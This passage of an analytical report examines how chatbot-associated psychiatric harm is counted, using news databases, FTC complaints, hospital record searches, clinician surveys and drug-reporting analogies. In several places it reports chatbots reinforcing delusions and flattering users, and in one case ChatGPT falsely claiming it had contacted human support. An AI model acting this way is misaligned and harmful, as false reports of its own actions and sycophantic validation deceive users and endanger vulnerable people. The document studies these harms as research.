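All three databases rely on journalism, so the cases they contain depend partly on what journalists cover. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed news stories that linked a psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They searched Google News for chatbot terms combined with words such as "psychosis", "suicide", "delusion" and "hospitalization". They screened the first 100 results of each search and kept stories in English or French, from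 recognised outlets, that described a specific case. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, and these covered 36 cases.

Of the 61 articles with a recorded outcome, 35 (57.4%) reported a suicide, 12 (19.7%) a psychiatric hospital admission, and only two a suicide attempt. In the general population, attempts far outnumber suicides, so these proportions must be very different from those among people harmed by chatbots. Of the support group's 185 accounts, only four (2.2%) described a suicide, but 21.1% described a hospital admission, which is close to the share in the news articles.

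The review's abstract refers to 61 "cases", but these are 61 articles about 36 cases. Counting articles inflates the share of events that several outlets cover. Suppose four outlets each report the same 10 suicides, while 20 other episodes get one article each. Suicides would then account for 40 of 60 articles (67%) but only 10 of 30 cases (33%). The paper does not say how many separate suicides its 35 articles cover. Its discussion mentions "at least 3 cases" of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had contributed.

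The search also favoured severe outcomes. Three of the five supplementary searches were for suicide or self-harm, and none of the search terms referred to dependence, loneliness or divorce. A story about someone who had dropped all their friends for a companion app would have been found only by chance. Although the search went back to November 2022, every article dates from between September 2025 and January 2026. This is probably due more to how Google News ranks old stories than to when people came to harm.

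Lawsuits seem to drive much of the coverage. At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned one, and lawsuits give journalists a named family, a dated event and often the chat logs. Of the 61 articles with information about their main evidence, 34 relied mainly on logs or screenshots and one on police or medical records. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly raised another explanation for what had happened.

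Chung and colleagues state that their percentages describe news coverage and do not measure how often chatbot users come to harm, because there is no denominator. Of 21 articles about minors, 19 reported a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults aged 18 to 64. Teenagers' non-fatal crises may rarely become news, since parents and editors both have good reasons to keep a living child out of the papers. That explanation is at least as likely as chatbots being deadlier for teenagers.

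The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even while its number of stories rises, for example if deepfakes suddenly get more attention.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accepts complaints from the public. It records complaints whether or not they are newsworthy, so they might include some of the milder cases that journalists ignore. Reporters obtained the complaints about chatbots through public-records requests.

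For *'This Was Trauma by Simulation'*, Gizmodo asked for a year's complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Many had nothing to do with mental health. People reported that they could not cancel subscriptions or had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites, and one reported that a puppy fell ill after its owner followed ChatGPT's feeding advice. Gizmodo printed eight of the more disturbing complaints, although its article says seven.

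Three of the eight describe delusions fairly plainly. A mother in Utah wrote that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was telling him not to take his medication. Someone in Louisiana accused ChatGPT of deliberately keeping them delusional for weeks. A person in their early sixties in Virginia had come to believe that assassins were after them and had been awake for more than 24 hours. These three are about 3% of the 93 complaints, but Gizmodo did not print every complaint, so there may be others.

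Two more of the eight are harder to classify. One, from Washington state, includes the statement "the user was not hallucinating" and is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that a chatbot wrote at least part of it. In the other, from North Carolina, the writer accuses OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint". If both describe delusions, the total is five, though nobody can diagnose a stranger from a complaint form. People who still hold a delusion will complain about what they believe has happened to them, such as a theft, so a search for the word "delusion" would miss their complaints.

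The raw complaints that the FTC (2025) released in response to another request contain a similar example. A European user accuses OpenAI of stealing their ideas and offers as proof that three versions of ChatGPT "independently confirmed the theft". The complaint could be an ordinary intellectual property dispute, or a chatbot-associated delusion filed as one. Most of the surrounding complaints concern billing, lost data and blocked accounts.

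That other request came from the news site FedScoop, whose *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints. They cover several companies, including xAI and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so the figure can't be compared with Gizmodo's 93 to show a rise. One complaint is an example of dependence. After OpenAI abruptly removed its GPT-4o model, the writer shook uncontrollably and could eat nothing but soup, and a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. The writer blames OpenAI for taking the chatbot away and says it had been helping. Whether this person belongs in a count of people harmed by chatbots depends on the case definition.

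The complaints also show how people end up complaining to a government agency. The mother in Utah wrote to the FTC because she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. A chronically ill user in Pennsylvania waited for help because ChatGPT had said it was contacting human support every hour, when it had contacted nobody. Brooks received a similar false assurance about a month later.

Gizmodo put ChatGPT's users at about 700 million a week, so 93 complaints in a year is roughly one for every 7.5 million users. Many users live outside the United States and would never think of complaining to the FTC, but the ratio would be tiny even without them. Most fraud victims don't complain to an agency either, even though they usually know they have lost money. People who complain to the FTC also get little in return. The agency told FedScoop that it does not respond to each complaint, but uses them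 to spot trends and decide what to investigate. Nobody has checked whether the complaints are true, and outsiders can't because the FTC removes names before releasing them.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

The standard way to combine these sources and estimate how many cases they all miss would be capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net another batch later. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the new batch, that batch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

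Lists of people can work the same way. Suppose that list A names 60 people harmed by chatbots, list B names 50, and 15 people are on both. List B has caught 15 of the 60 people on list A, or 25%. If it has also caught 25% of everyone else, then its 50 names are a quarter of the total:

*total = (people on A × people on B) ÷ people on both = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200*

The two lists contain 95 different people (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 of the estimated 200 are on neither. Because only 15 people are on both lists, chance makes the estimate fairly rough, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 127 to 273.

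The calculation assumes that being on list A makes a person no more likely to be on list B. Lists that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption badly. Suppose again that there are 200 true cases, and that 50 of them have been in the news:

| | In the news | Not in the news | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| On list A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On list B | 35 | 15 | 50 |
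| On both lists | 28 | 2 | 30 |

List B has 70% of the cases in the news, so it shares 28 of list A's 40 such cases. It has 10% of the others, so it shares 2 of list A's 20. The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has doubled from 15 to 30, so the formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100, half the true number. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor overlap in the same way, because a suicide that makes headlines will probably be in both and an unreported one in neither.

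A researcher who knew which cases had been in the news could do the calculation separately for each group. That gives 40 × 35 ÷ 28 = 50 and 20 × 15 ÷ 2 = 150, which add up to the correct 200. But the estimate of 150 is based on only two people who were on both lists. One more such person would have lowered it to 100, and one fewer would have raised it to 300.

The estimate can also be too high. Researchers have to recognise the same person on both lists to find the overlap, which is difficult because the FTC and the Human Line Project both remove names. Each missed match makes the overlap look smaller and raises the estimate. The estimate is also too high if the lists reach different sorts of people, as they might if hospital patients rarely joined a support group on Discord.

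Better matching would not help count the people who tell nobody. If the original example included 800 more people like this, the lists would still hold 60 and 50 names with 15 in common, and the formula would still give 200, though the true total would be 1,000. Adding a third or fourth list would not help unless these people had some chance of being on it.

### Are the databases for counting at all?

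People who run incident databases could fairly reply that they never set out to measure how common harm is. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* traces the idea partly to the CVE program, a public catalogue of software security flaws, and describes the aim as making similar incidents less likely. One well-documented case can be enough for that. An engineer who reads about a chatbot that falsely promised to alert human staff can fix the fault without knowing how many users it misled. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat the database as a census or use its counts to compare the safety of products. They expect it to over-represent spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language stories, and point out that a lack of records is not evidence that nothing happened.

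This is a good answer to the complaint that the databases can't produce a rate. But the databases have probably fallen short as warnings about chatbots, in two ways.

First, direct reports can reveal harm sooner than a database that relies on the press. The mother in Utah filed her complaint with the government in March 2025. Soon afterwards, Brisson, a house painter who gathered cases with a Google form, turned up deaths and hospitalisations through his first messages on Reddit. A press-based database could learn of these cases only after a journalist did, and the Utah complaint became public only through Gizmodo's request, at least four months after it was filed.

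The warnings are also mostly about deaths. When the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed mentioned safeguards, they most often mentioned self-harm detection, crisis prompts and parental controls. These are sensible responses to a teenager's suicide, but they would have done nothing for Brooks, a grown man who was excited about mathematics, or for a woman losing touch with her friends. A company that learned only from published incidents would have little reason to work on either problem.

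The databases are more useful as documentation. Court papers and news stories can go behind paywalls or offline, and the AI Incident Database's editors save the full text with its date and author. However, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that the lack of a standard format hampers analysis. The paper is about infrastructure such as telecoms, but the point applies to chatbots too, since one record may include how long someone used a chatbot and another may omit it.

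### The European reporting duty

The databases depend on somebody choosing to report an incident, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents. As *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* quotes it, the Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to a person's health. Serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law and major disruption of critical infrastructure also count.

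"Indirectly" is broad enough that a suicide after months of encouragement from a chatbot could qualify, and so could a psychosis that put someone in hospital. A divorce or a lapsed friendship would not, unless someone could also show serious harm to health. Delusions like Brooks's, which lasted weeks but did not put him in hospital, are borderline.

The larger gap is that Article 73 of the Act requires reports only from providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, policing and certain medical devices, but not general chatbots or companion apps. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. That duty could cover ChatGPT through the model it runs on. The maker of a small companion app that rents its model from a larger company would have no such duty itself.

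Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it start on 2 August 2026. The Act as passed set the same date for Article 73 to take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 would apply to very little until then.

Both duties also depend on the company finding out about the harm. Article 73 gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, or 10 if someone has died, and the reports go to authorities rather than to a public list. Doctors report only a small share of drug side effects even though they see patients face to face, whereas a chatbot company usually hears about harm from the user, if at all. Even a direct report may have no effect, as happened with Brooks's.

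## What psychiatric records and clinicians' reports show

Hospitals see some of the people whom companies and newspapers never hear about. The police or a relative may bring in a patient who has never thought of a chatbot as a problem, and staff will still write notes on the visit. The hospital also knows how many other patients it treated over the same period, which gives researchers a denominator that the support group's reports, the incident databases and the complaint files lack.

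### Two searches of patients' notes

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, all of Aarhus University in Denmark, made an early search of this kind for *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. They took the records of all 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. Staff had written more than 10.7 million notes about these patients. The researchers searched them for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings such as "chatboot" and "ChatJPT", which they got by asking ChatGPT. (It listed "ChatGBT" twice.)

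The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, or roughly one note in 59,000. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and discussed any they disagreed on. They counted a patient as a case if chatbot use might have contributed to the symptoms. This included reinforcing a delusion, triggering mania, using ChatGPT to count calories while having an eating disorder, and asking it about suicide methods.

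Thirty-eight patients met this definition. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania, depression and anxiety, each with no more than four patients. The researchers could not give exact numbers for these categories or describe individual cases because someone might have recognised the patients. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as making sense of their symptoms, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

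Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee started a similar search after they noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026 as *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words, including "AI" itself, and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis.

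Лищук (2026) reported in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, for the Russian science site N+1, that the hospital had seen 215,712 mental health patients in more than 578,000 encounters, which were narrowed to 187 encounters with 73 patients. Three raters then read the notes and judged that chatbot use had worsened the symptoms of 28 patients, whom they classed as having "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

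| | Aarhus | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Denominator | 53,974 patients of a regional psychiatric service | 215,712 patients who received mental health care |
| Search words | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | AI-related words, including "AI" and "ChatGPT" |
| Case definition | Chatbot use may have contributed to any psychiatric symptom | Chatbot use worsened symptoms in a patient with a psychosis diagnosis |
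| Cases | 38 (0.070%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Delusions or psychosis only | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

### How much of the gap is definition

The headline rate of harm was more than five times as high at Aarhus as at Vanderbilt. But the Danish total includes people with eating disorders and anxiety, whom the Vanderbilt researchers would have excluded for not having a psychosis diagnosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions lowers the Aarhus rate to 0.020%, about 1.6 times Vanderbilt's.

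Chance could account for a difference of that size. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is 0.010% to 0.036% for Aarhus and 0.009% to 0.019% for Vanderbilt.

Even these two rates aren't fully comparable. The Danish team filed each patient under one main problem, so some patients filed under mania may also have had delusions. Adding all the manic patients, at most four, would raise the Danish rate to at most 0.028%. Vanderbilt's rate depends most on how we count the 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Some may have had unrecorded use. If all of them had used a chatbot and it had made them worse, Vanderbilt's rate would double to 0.026% and exceed the Danish rate of 0.020%.

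The number of cases found also depends on the search words. Only 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases matched the word "ChatGPT". The Danish search also included "chatbot", so it would have caught some of the other 13, but it would have missed a note that mentioned only "an AI" or Replika.

The two denominators also cover different groups of patients. The Danish patients had all reached a specialist psychiatric service. Vanderbilt counted everyone who had received mental health care there, which may well include more people with milder problems who were unlikely to become psychotic.

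Neither figure is a rate among chatbot users. Many of the patients will never have used a chatbot, and most chatbot users are not psychiatric patients. OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but it is a share of ChatGPT's weekly users and so represents far more people. Someone like Allan Brooks, who was not hospitalized, would probably not be counted among either the cases or the patients.

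### What part the chatbot played

The Vanderbilt raters also sorted their 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using four categories from a paper that two co-authors wrote with John Torous, a Harvard Medical School psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis. Torous explains the four roles in Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*

| Role | What it means | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of them | 3 |
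| Amplifier | The chatbot worsens symptoms that the person already has | 18 |
| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot, for example that it has supernatural powers | 6 |
| Co-author | User and chatbot build up a story over time that encourages risky action | 0 or 1 |

Torous's example of a co-author is the chatbot that encouraged a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the queen. Accounts of the study differ on whether Vanderbilt had such a case. Лищук lists one. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an article on a Korean blog, lists none and leaves one patient unclassified.

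The boundary between catalyst and amplifier is blurry. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, but the raters called the chatbot a catalyst in only three cases. At least 14 first-episode patients therefore either already had symptoms that the chatbot made worse or fell into another category. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Only 11 of the 28 patients were past their first episode, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier cases were first episodes. The Vanderbilt raters seem to have accepted early symptoms as enough for the amplifier label.

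Early psychosis often develops over months, and patients may remember its beginning poorly. Suppose a student sleeps badly in January, starts to suspect her flatmates in February and begins talking to ChatGPT about them in March. Unless someone such as her sister mentions the earlier symptoms, her doctor may conclude that the chatbot triggered her psychosis rather than made it worse.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient who would be a candidate for the catalyst category. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then discussed deeply personal matters with it. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American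 tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He wrote to several politicians, became increasingly erratic and entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, although staff later gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

Østergaard takes the case as support for the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The timing fits, and doctors found no physical illness or drug use that could explain the episode. But first manic episodes often occur in people's twenties anyway, and nobody can know how those eight weeks would have gone without ChatGPT. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, drug use was another possible explanation, and the clinicians treated the chatbot as one of several things that had made the patient worse.

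First episodes were much more common among Vanderbilt's 28 cases (61%) than among the neutral users (3 of 17, or 18%) or the patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use (8 of 28, or 29%). Chatbots will give answers at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, a psychologist who worked on the study, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" because they don't understand what is happening to them.

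Another explanation is that doctors question new patients at greater length. Lee points out that an initial interview may reveal chatbot use that nobody asks about on a patient's tenth visit. If so, the count would miss established patients with the same problem. The comparison with neutral users doesn't rule this out, because a doctor may note a long-standing patient's recipe search but miss a nightly conversation that the patient keeps secret.

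López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a plan by researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Dated logs could help establish the order of events, such as whether a patient was already suspicious of her flatmates when she first mentioned them to the chatbot. She and her doctor may be unable to reconstruct this later.

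### How a case gets into the notes

A search could find these patients only if they reached care, the chatbot came up in conversation, and a clinician recorded it in words that matched the search terms. The main advantage of records over complaints is that patients do not have to recognise the harm themselves. If a man tells his psychiatrist that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission, the psychiatrist can record evidence of harm that the man does not see.

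Many people never get care. Even among the accounts that the Human Line Project collected, about four fifths mentioned no hospital admission. Some of those people may have seen a therapist or a family doctor, but others probably saw nobody. People with emotional dependence are especially likely to be missing from clinical records. Losing touch with friends rarely brings anyone to an emergency department, and neither team had a category for it. If the woman who stopped calling her friends saw a doctor about low mood, the notes might record depression and omit the companion app.

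People who do see a doctor may not mention the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on patients' use of language models, concluded that patients rarely volunteer that they use them. In the RAND survey, most of the young people who took advice from a chatbot had told nobody, but the survey had no question specifically about doctors, so it doesn't measure what share had not told one.

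After adjustment for differences between the groups, chatbot users' odds of having discussed mental health with a doctor in the previous six months were 1.89 times those of other young people. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.18 to 3.03, but excludes equal odds. Kahlon and colleagues infer that some of the users who had told nobody had probably had a consultation in which they could have told a doctor.

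Patients may also mention the chatbot but not what they talk about with it. A patient may tell her doctor that she uses ChatGPT "for company" without saying that it has told her to trust nobody else. The woman in Chatterjee's article confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, so a search of her therapist's notes could not have found them.

Clinicians could close part of this gap by asking patients about chatbots, but according to Kahlon and colleagues, such questions are not yet a standard part of a first appointment. Staff in the Danish services did not ask patients systematically either. Petrova (2026) explains in *AI and mental health* that the cases there came from patients who happened to mention chatbots. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how often clinicians ask.

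Clinics can learn about patients' experiences with chatbots by asking directly. For *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to new patients at a psychotherapy outpatient clinic in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 patients who answered whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health, 245 (30.1%) said yes. Among the 197 users who answered a further question about personal crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful.

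In the Danish records, by contrast, only 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%) had a note that mentioned a chatbot for any reason. The German figure is about 130 times as high. Much of that difference is real, since the German patients came later, when more people used chatbots, and had sought psychotherapy instead of, say, emergency treatment for schizophrenia. But even if only 3% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for their mental health, a tenth of the German share, the notes would have mentioned it for fewer than one user in 12.

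That fraction applies to chatbot use in general. Psychiatrists probably record harmful use more often, since they have more reason to note that ChatGPT advised a patient to stop her medication than that she asked it for breathing exercises. The detection fraction for harm could therefore be several times higher than for use, but neither study provides a way to estimate it.

The same steps make a rising count hard to interpret. Notes about chatbots became more frequent over the Danish study period, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise in harmful cases to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date. The excess could reflect GPT-4o's flattery, which the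 researchers point to, but it could also reflect the hundreds of millions of people who started using ChatGPT in those years, or doctors who had begun to read about "AI psychosis" in the newspapers.

A hospital could distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in doctors' attention to it by asking every new patient the same question from a fixed date. A later rise in recorded cases couldn't then come from more doctors thinking to ask, though patients might still become more willing to answer.

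### A hidden iceberg or a missing wave

Østergaard believes the Danish study found only "the tip of the iceberg", because it could count only what staff had written down. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, and has since heard from many users and especially their relatives. Those messages show that cases exist outside the records. But people would be expected to write to a psychiatrist known for the subject, so the number of messages shows little about how many cases there are.

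Torous formed nearly the opposite impression in Boston. After reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients that never came. He told Harvard that psychiatrists are generally not seeing people arrive at hospital and blame AI, and that he is comfortable calling cases where AI acts as a catalyst "very rare". Lee reports that Iris Sommer, a psychiatrist not involved in the Vanderbilt study, was surprised by how few cases it found.

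Briefly's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All* reports that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, counted a dozen patients in one year who needed hospital care and in whose episodes AI had played a significant role. His count may not be typical, because San Francisco has an unusual number of people who work with AI, and a doctor with a known interest may get referrals that other doctors do not. Even so, a dozen patients are hard to dismiss as media rumor.

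If a psychiatrist has not seen a wave of cases, that is good evidence against an epidemic, but it does not show whether the true total is close to Vanderbilt's count or several times larger. At Vanderbilt's rate of 0.013%, a psychiatrist who had treated 500 patients over the same period would have about a 6% chance of having seen even one case. If the true rate were ten times as high, the chance would still be only about 48%, and very few such psychiatrists would have seen more than two or three cases. Torous treats psychosis, so he should meet more of these patients than an average psychiatrist does, but the absence of a wave in his clinic still leaves the same uncertainty.

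Whether patients say "AI caused this" is also a poor test of harm, because people who have lost insight won't say it. The man who wanted to save Europe from tariffs was admitted to a ward because his behaviour had become erratic, and he presumably thought well of ChatGPT at the time.

Østergaard and Torous are partly talking about different things. Torous calls only catalysts "very rare" and thinks the other roles are more common. Østergaard mainly worries that chatbots worsen delusions in people who are already ill or about to be. Vanderbilt's split of three catalysts to 18 amplifiers is consistent with both views. Torous is probably right that few people with no earlier symptoms reach hospital because of a chatbot. Østergaard is surely right that notes written by staff who did not ask about chatbots will miss cases, though nobody has measured how many.

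### Asking clinicians what they have seen

Researchers can also survey clinicians directly instead of searching their notes. The American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, and 77% reported that their patients used AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Of the psychologists whose patients used it for therapy or companionship, more than a third had seen some level of dependency. This is one of the few clinical figures on dependence, since neither search of records had a category for it.

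Fifteen percent reported that patients had developed delusional thinking associated with AI. The article doesn't make clear whether this is 15% of all the psychologists or only of those whose patients used AI in some particular way, so the number could be about 180 or perhaps only 60.

*The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, published by JMIR Publications, describes a smaller survey, with 97 submissions from members of the society in January and February 2026. Asked whether they had treated any cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, 31 of the 93 who answered (33.3%) said yes. The summary, however, presents this as the share who had "encountered" someone using AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. A patient who asks ChatGPT how to sleep better would fit that description, but not clearly the one in the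 question. The result would be alarming under the question's wording but surprisingly low under the summary's.

Clearer wording would not turn such an answer into a rate. Suppose that each patient has the same small probability *p* of being a case, and that each clinician has seen *n* patients. The share of clinicians who have seen at least one case is then:

*share who say yes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a third of clinicians say yes and each has seen 100 patients, *p* is about 0.4%. If each has seen 1,000 patients, *p* is about 0.04%. If they also count what they have heard from four colleagues who have each seen 1,000 patients, *n* is 5,000 and *p* is about 0.008%. The same 33.3% is consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 50, and the survey summary gives no patient numbers that would narrow the range.

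The formula also assumes that no two clinicians have seen the same patient. But one man may see an emergency doctor, a ward psychiatrist and a therapist within a month, and all three can truthfully answer yes. Clinicians who have had a memorable case may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Each clinician decides what counts as a case, so one may count a patient who names her chatbot while another counts only patients admitted to hospital.

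Researchers could run a more useful survey by asking clinicians how many patients they saw last month, how many of those patients met a written definition of chatbot-related harm, and whether a colleague was also treating any of the patients who met it. The answers would give a rate among patients in care, if the clinicians had asked those patients about chatbots.

### Reporting chatbot harm like a drug side effect

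Doctors can already report suspected harm from a medicine without proving that the medicine caused it. In Britain, they can send reports to the Yellow Card scheme, which the government set up in 1964 after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, health professionals and the public can report to the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch programme. Lee wants a similar scheme for chatbots and notes that researchers at the University of Montreal have proposed one.

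The low standard of proof would suit these cases because a psychiatrist could report the man with the tariff theory without deciding whether ChatGPT was a catalyst or an amplifier, and a relative could report someone who refuses to see a doctor.

Most drug side effects never reach the schemes set up to collect reports of them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of side effects that doctors had reported with a fuller count from a more intensive method, such as going through patients' records. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

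The median share of side effects reported is 6%, so each report represents about 17 cases. If 82% of side effects go unreported, each report represents between five and six cases, and if 98% do, it represents 50. Someone who wanted to multiply chatbot reports by a factor from drug research would have to choose one from this range, and then consider how chatbots differ from drugs. Severity doesn't determine which factor to use either. In some of the studies of general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often, but in the hospital studies that looked at this, about 95% of serious reactions still went unreported.

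Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009), in *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed why health professionals often don't report suspected reactions. Many thought that only severe reactions needed reporting. Others feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, or thought it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible. All of these reasons would probably be stronger for chatbots, partly because a clinician may not know that a patient uses one, whereas a doctor who prescribed a drug knows that the patient was supposed to take it.

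Drug regulators can still learn something from the few reports they get, because they compare reports with one another instead of dividing them by the number of users. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

*ratio = share of reports about product A that mention the harm ÷ share of reports about other products that mention it*

If a scheme has received 200 reports about chatbot A, 40 of which mention delusions (20%), and 1,000 reports about other chatbots, 50 of which mention delusions (5%), the ratio of the two percentages is 4. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how many people use chatbot A. It also doesn't matter if 94% of all harm goes unreported, as long as delusions are over- or under-reported to the same degree for every chatbot. A ratio of 4 would be a good reason to look closely at chatbot A.

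Publicity can break that condition. If a newspaper reports that chatbot A made a man delusional, relatives of its other users may start sending in reports about delusions, and the ratio will rise even though the chatbot has not changed. The measure also cannot detect a harm that every chatbot causes equally.

A doctor who suspects that a chatbot harmed a patient currently has no obvious form for reporting it. MedWatch in the US and Yellow Card in the UK both take reports about medical devices, which can include software, but the law in both countries defines a device by its maker's intended purpose. An app sold as a treatment for depression can qualify, while a general chatbot such as ChatGPT ordinarily does not, even if the patient used it as a therapist. Lee observed in November 2026 that, without an official system, reports still collect in places such as victims' groups.

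Psychiatrists can instead publish a case report with the patient's consent, as Østergaard has urged. His own report on the man with the tariff theory appeared in August 2026, more than a year after the tariffs that inspired the delusion. A form would be quicker, but it would need different questions from a drug form, which can include questions about brand and dose. The clinicians who described the substance-induced psychosis suggest asking which models the patient uses, how often and for what, and how this affects work and relationships. Even the model's name may not be enough, because the unusually flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 had the same name as the version before it. A patient who answered "GPT-4o" could have been using either.

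## How fraud researchers count victims who stay silent

Fraud victims stay silent for some of the same reasons as people harmed by chatbots. Many feel foolish, and some still trust the person who deceived them. For example, FTC staff contact older people who have been paying criminals posing as FTC officials, and it can be hard to convince these people that the staff are genuine and the earlier callers were the scammers (FTC, 2025). But unlike chatbot researchers, fraud researchers have measured how many victims say nothing.

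### Who complains, and to whom

The FTC surveyed the American public about fraud in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Anderson, an economist then at the agency, explains that it began such surveys partly to check whether the complaints it received were representative of consumers' experiences. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) later combined the results of all three surveys.

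| Who received a complaint | Share of victims who complained to them |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment provider | About 12% |
| Any government body | Under 3% |
| A Better Business Bureau (a private group that handles complaints about companies) | Just over 2% |
| A government body or a Better Business Bureau | 4.8% |

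More than half of complaints to government went to local police or consumer offices, and fewer than 1% of victims wrote to a state or federal agency. The 45% figure barely changed over the 12 years.

The share of victims who complained varied a lot by type of fraud, though. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with under 20% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. Someone who finds a strange charge on a bill knows that something is wrong, but someone who has paid to remove a virus that never existed may be satisfied with the service. Chatbot-associated delusions are probably closer to the computer repair. Fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product went to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, perhaps because they blamed themselves when it didn't work.

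AARP, an American organisation for older people, found much higher reporting rates in 2025. In its survey, 21% of fraud victims had told local police and 14% had told the FBI or the FTC. Part of the difference may come from the size of the losses, since the median loss in the FTC's 2017 survey was only $100. The definition of a victim may also matter, because a survey that includes only people who call themselves fraud victims leaves out those who never recognised the fraud, and they are the least likely to report it. Even in AARP's survey, only about 43% of victims had warned anyone else, such as a friend or relative.

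### Checking complaints against customer lists

Surveys like these rely on people to remember and admit what happened. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) avoided this by starting with the victims' names. Raval, an FTC economist, took nine law enforcement cases in which the agency had the company's customer database. He counted the complaints about each company in Consumer Sentinel, which combines complaints to the FTC, other agencies and Better Business Bureaus.

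| Type of case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
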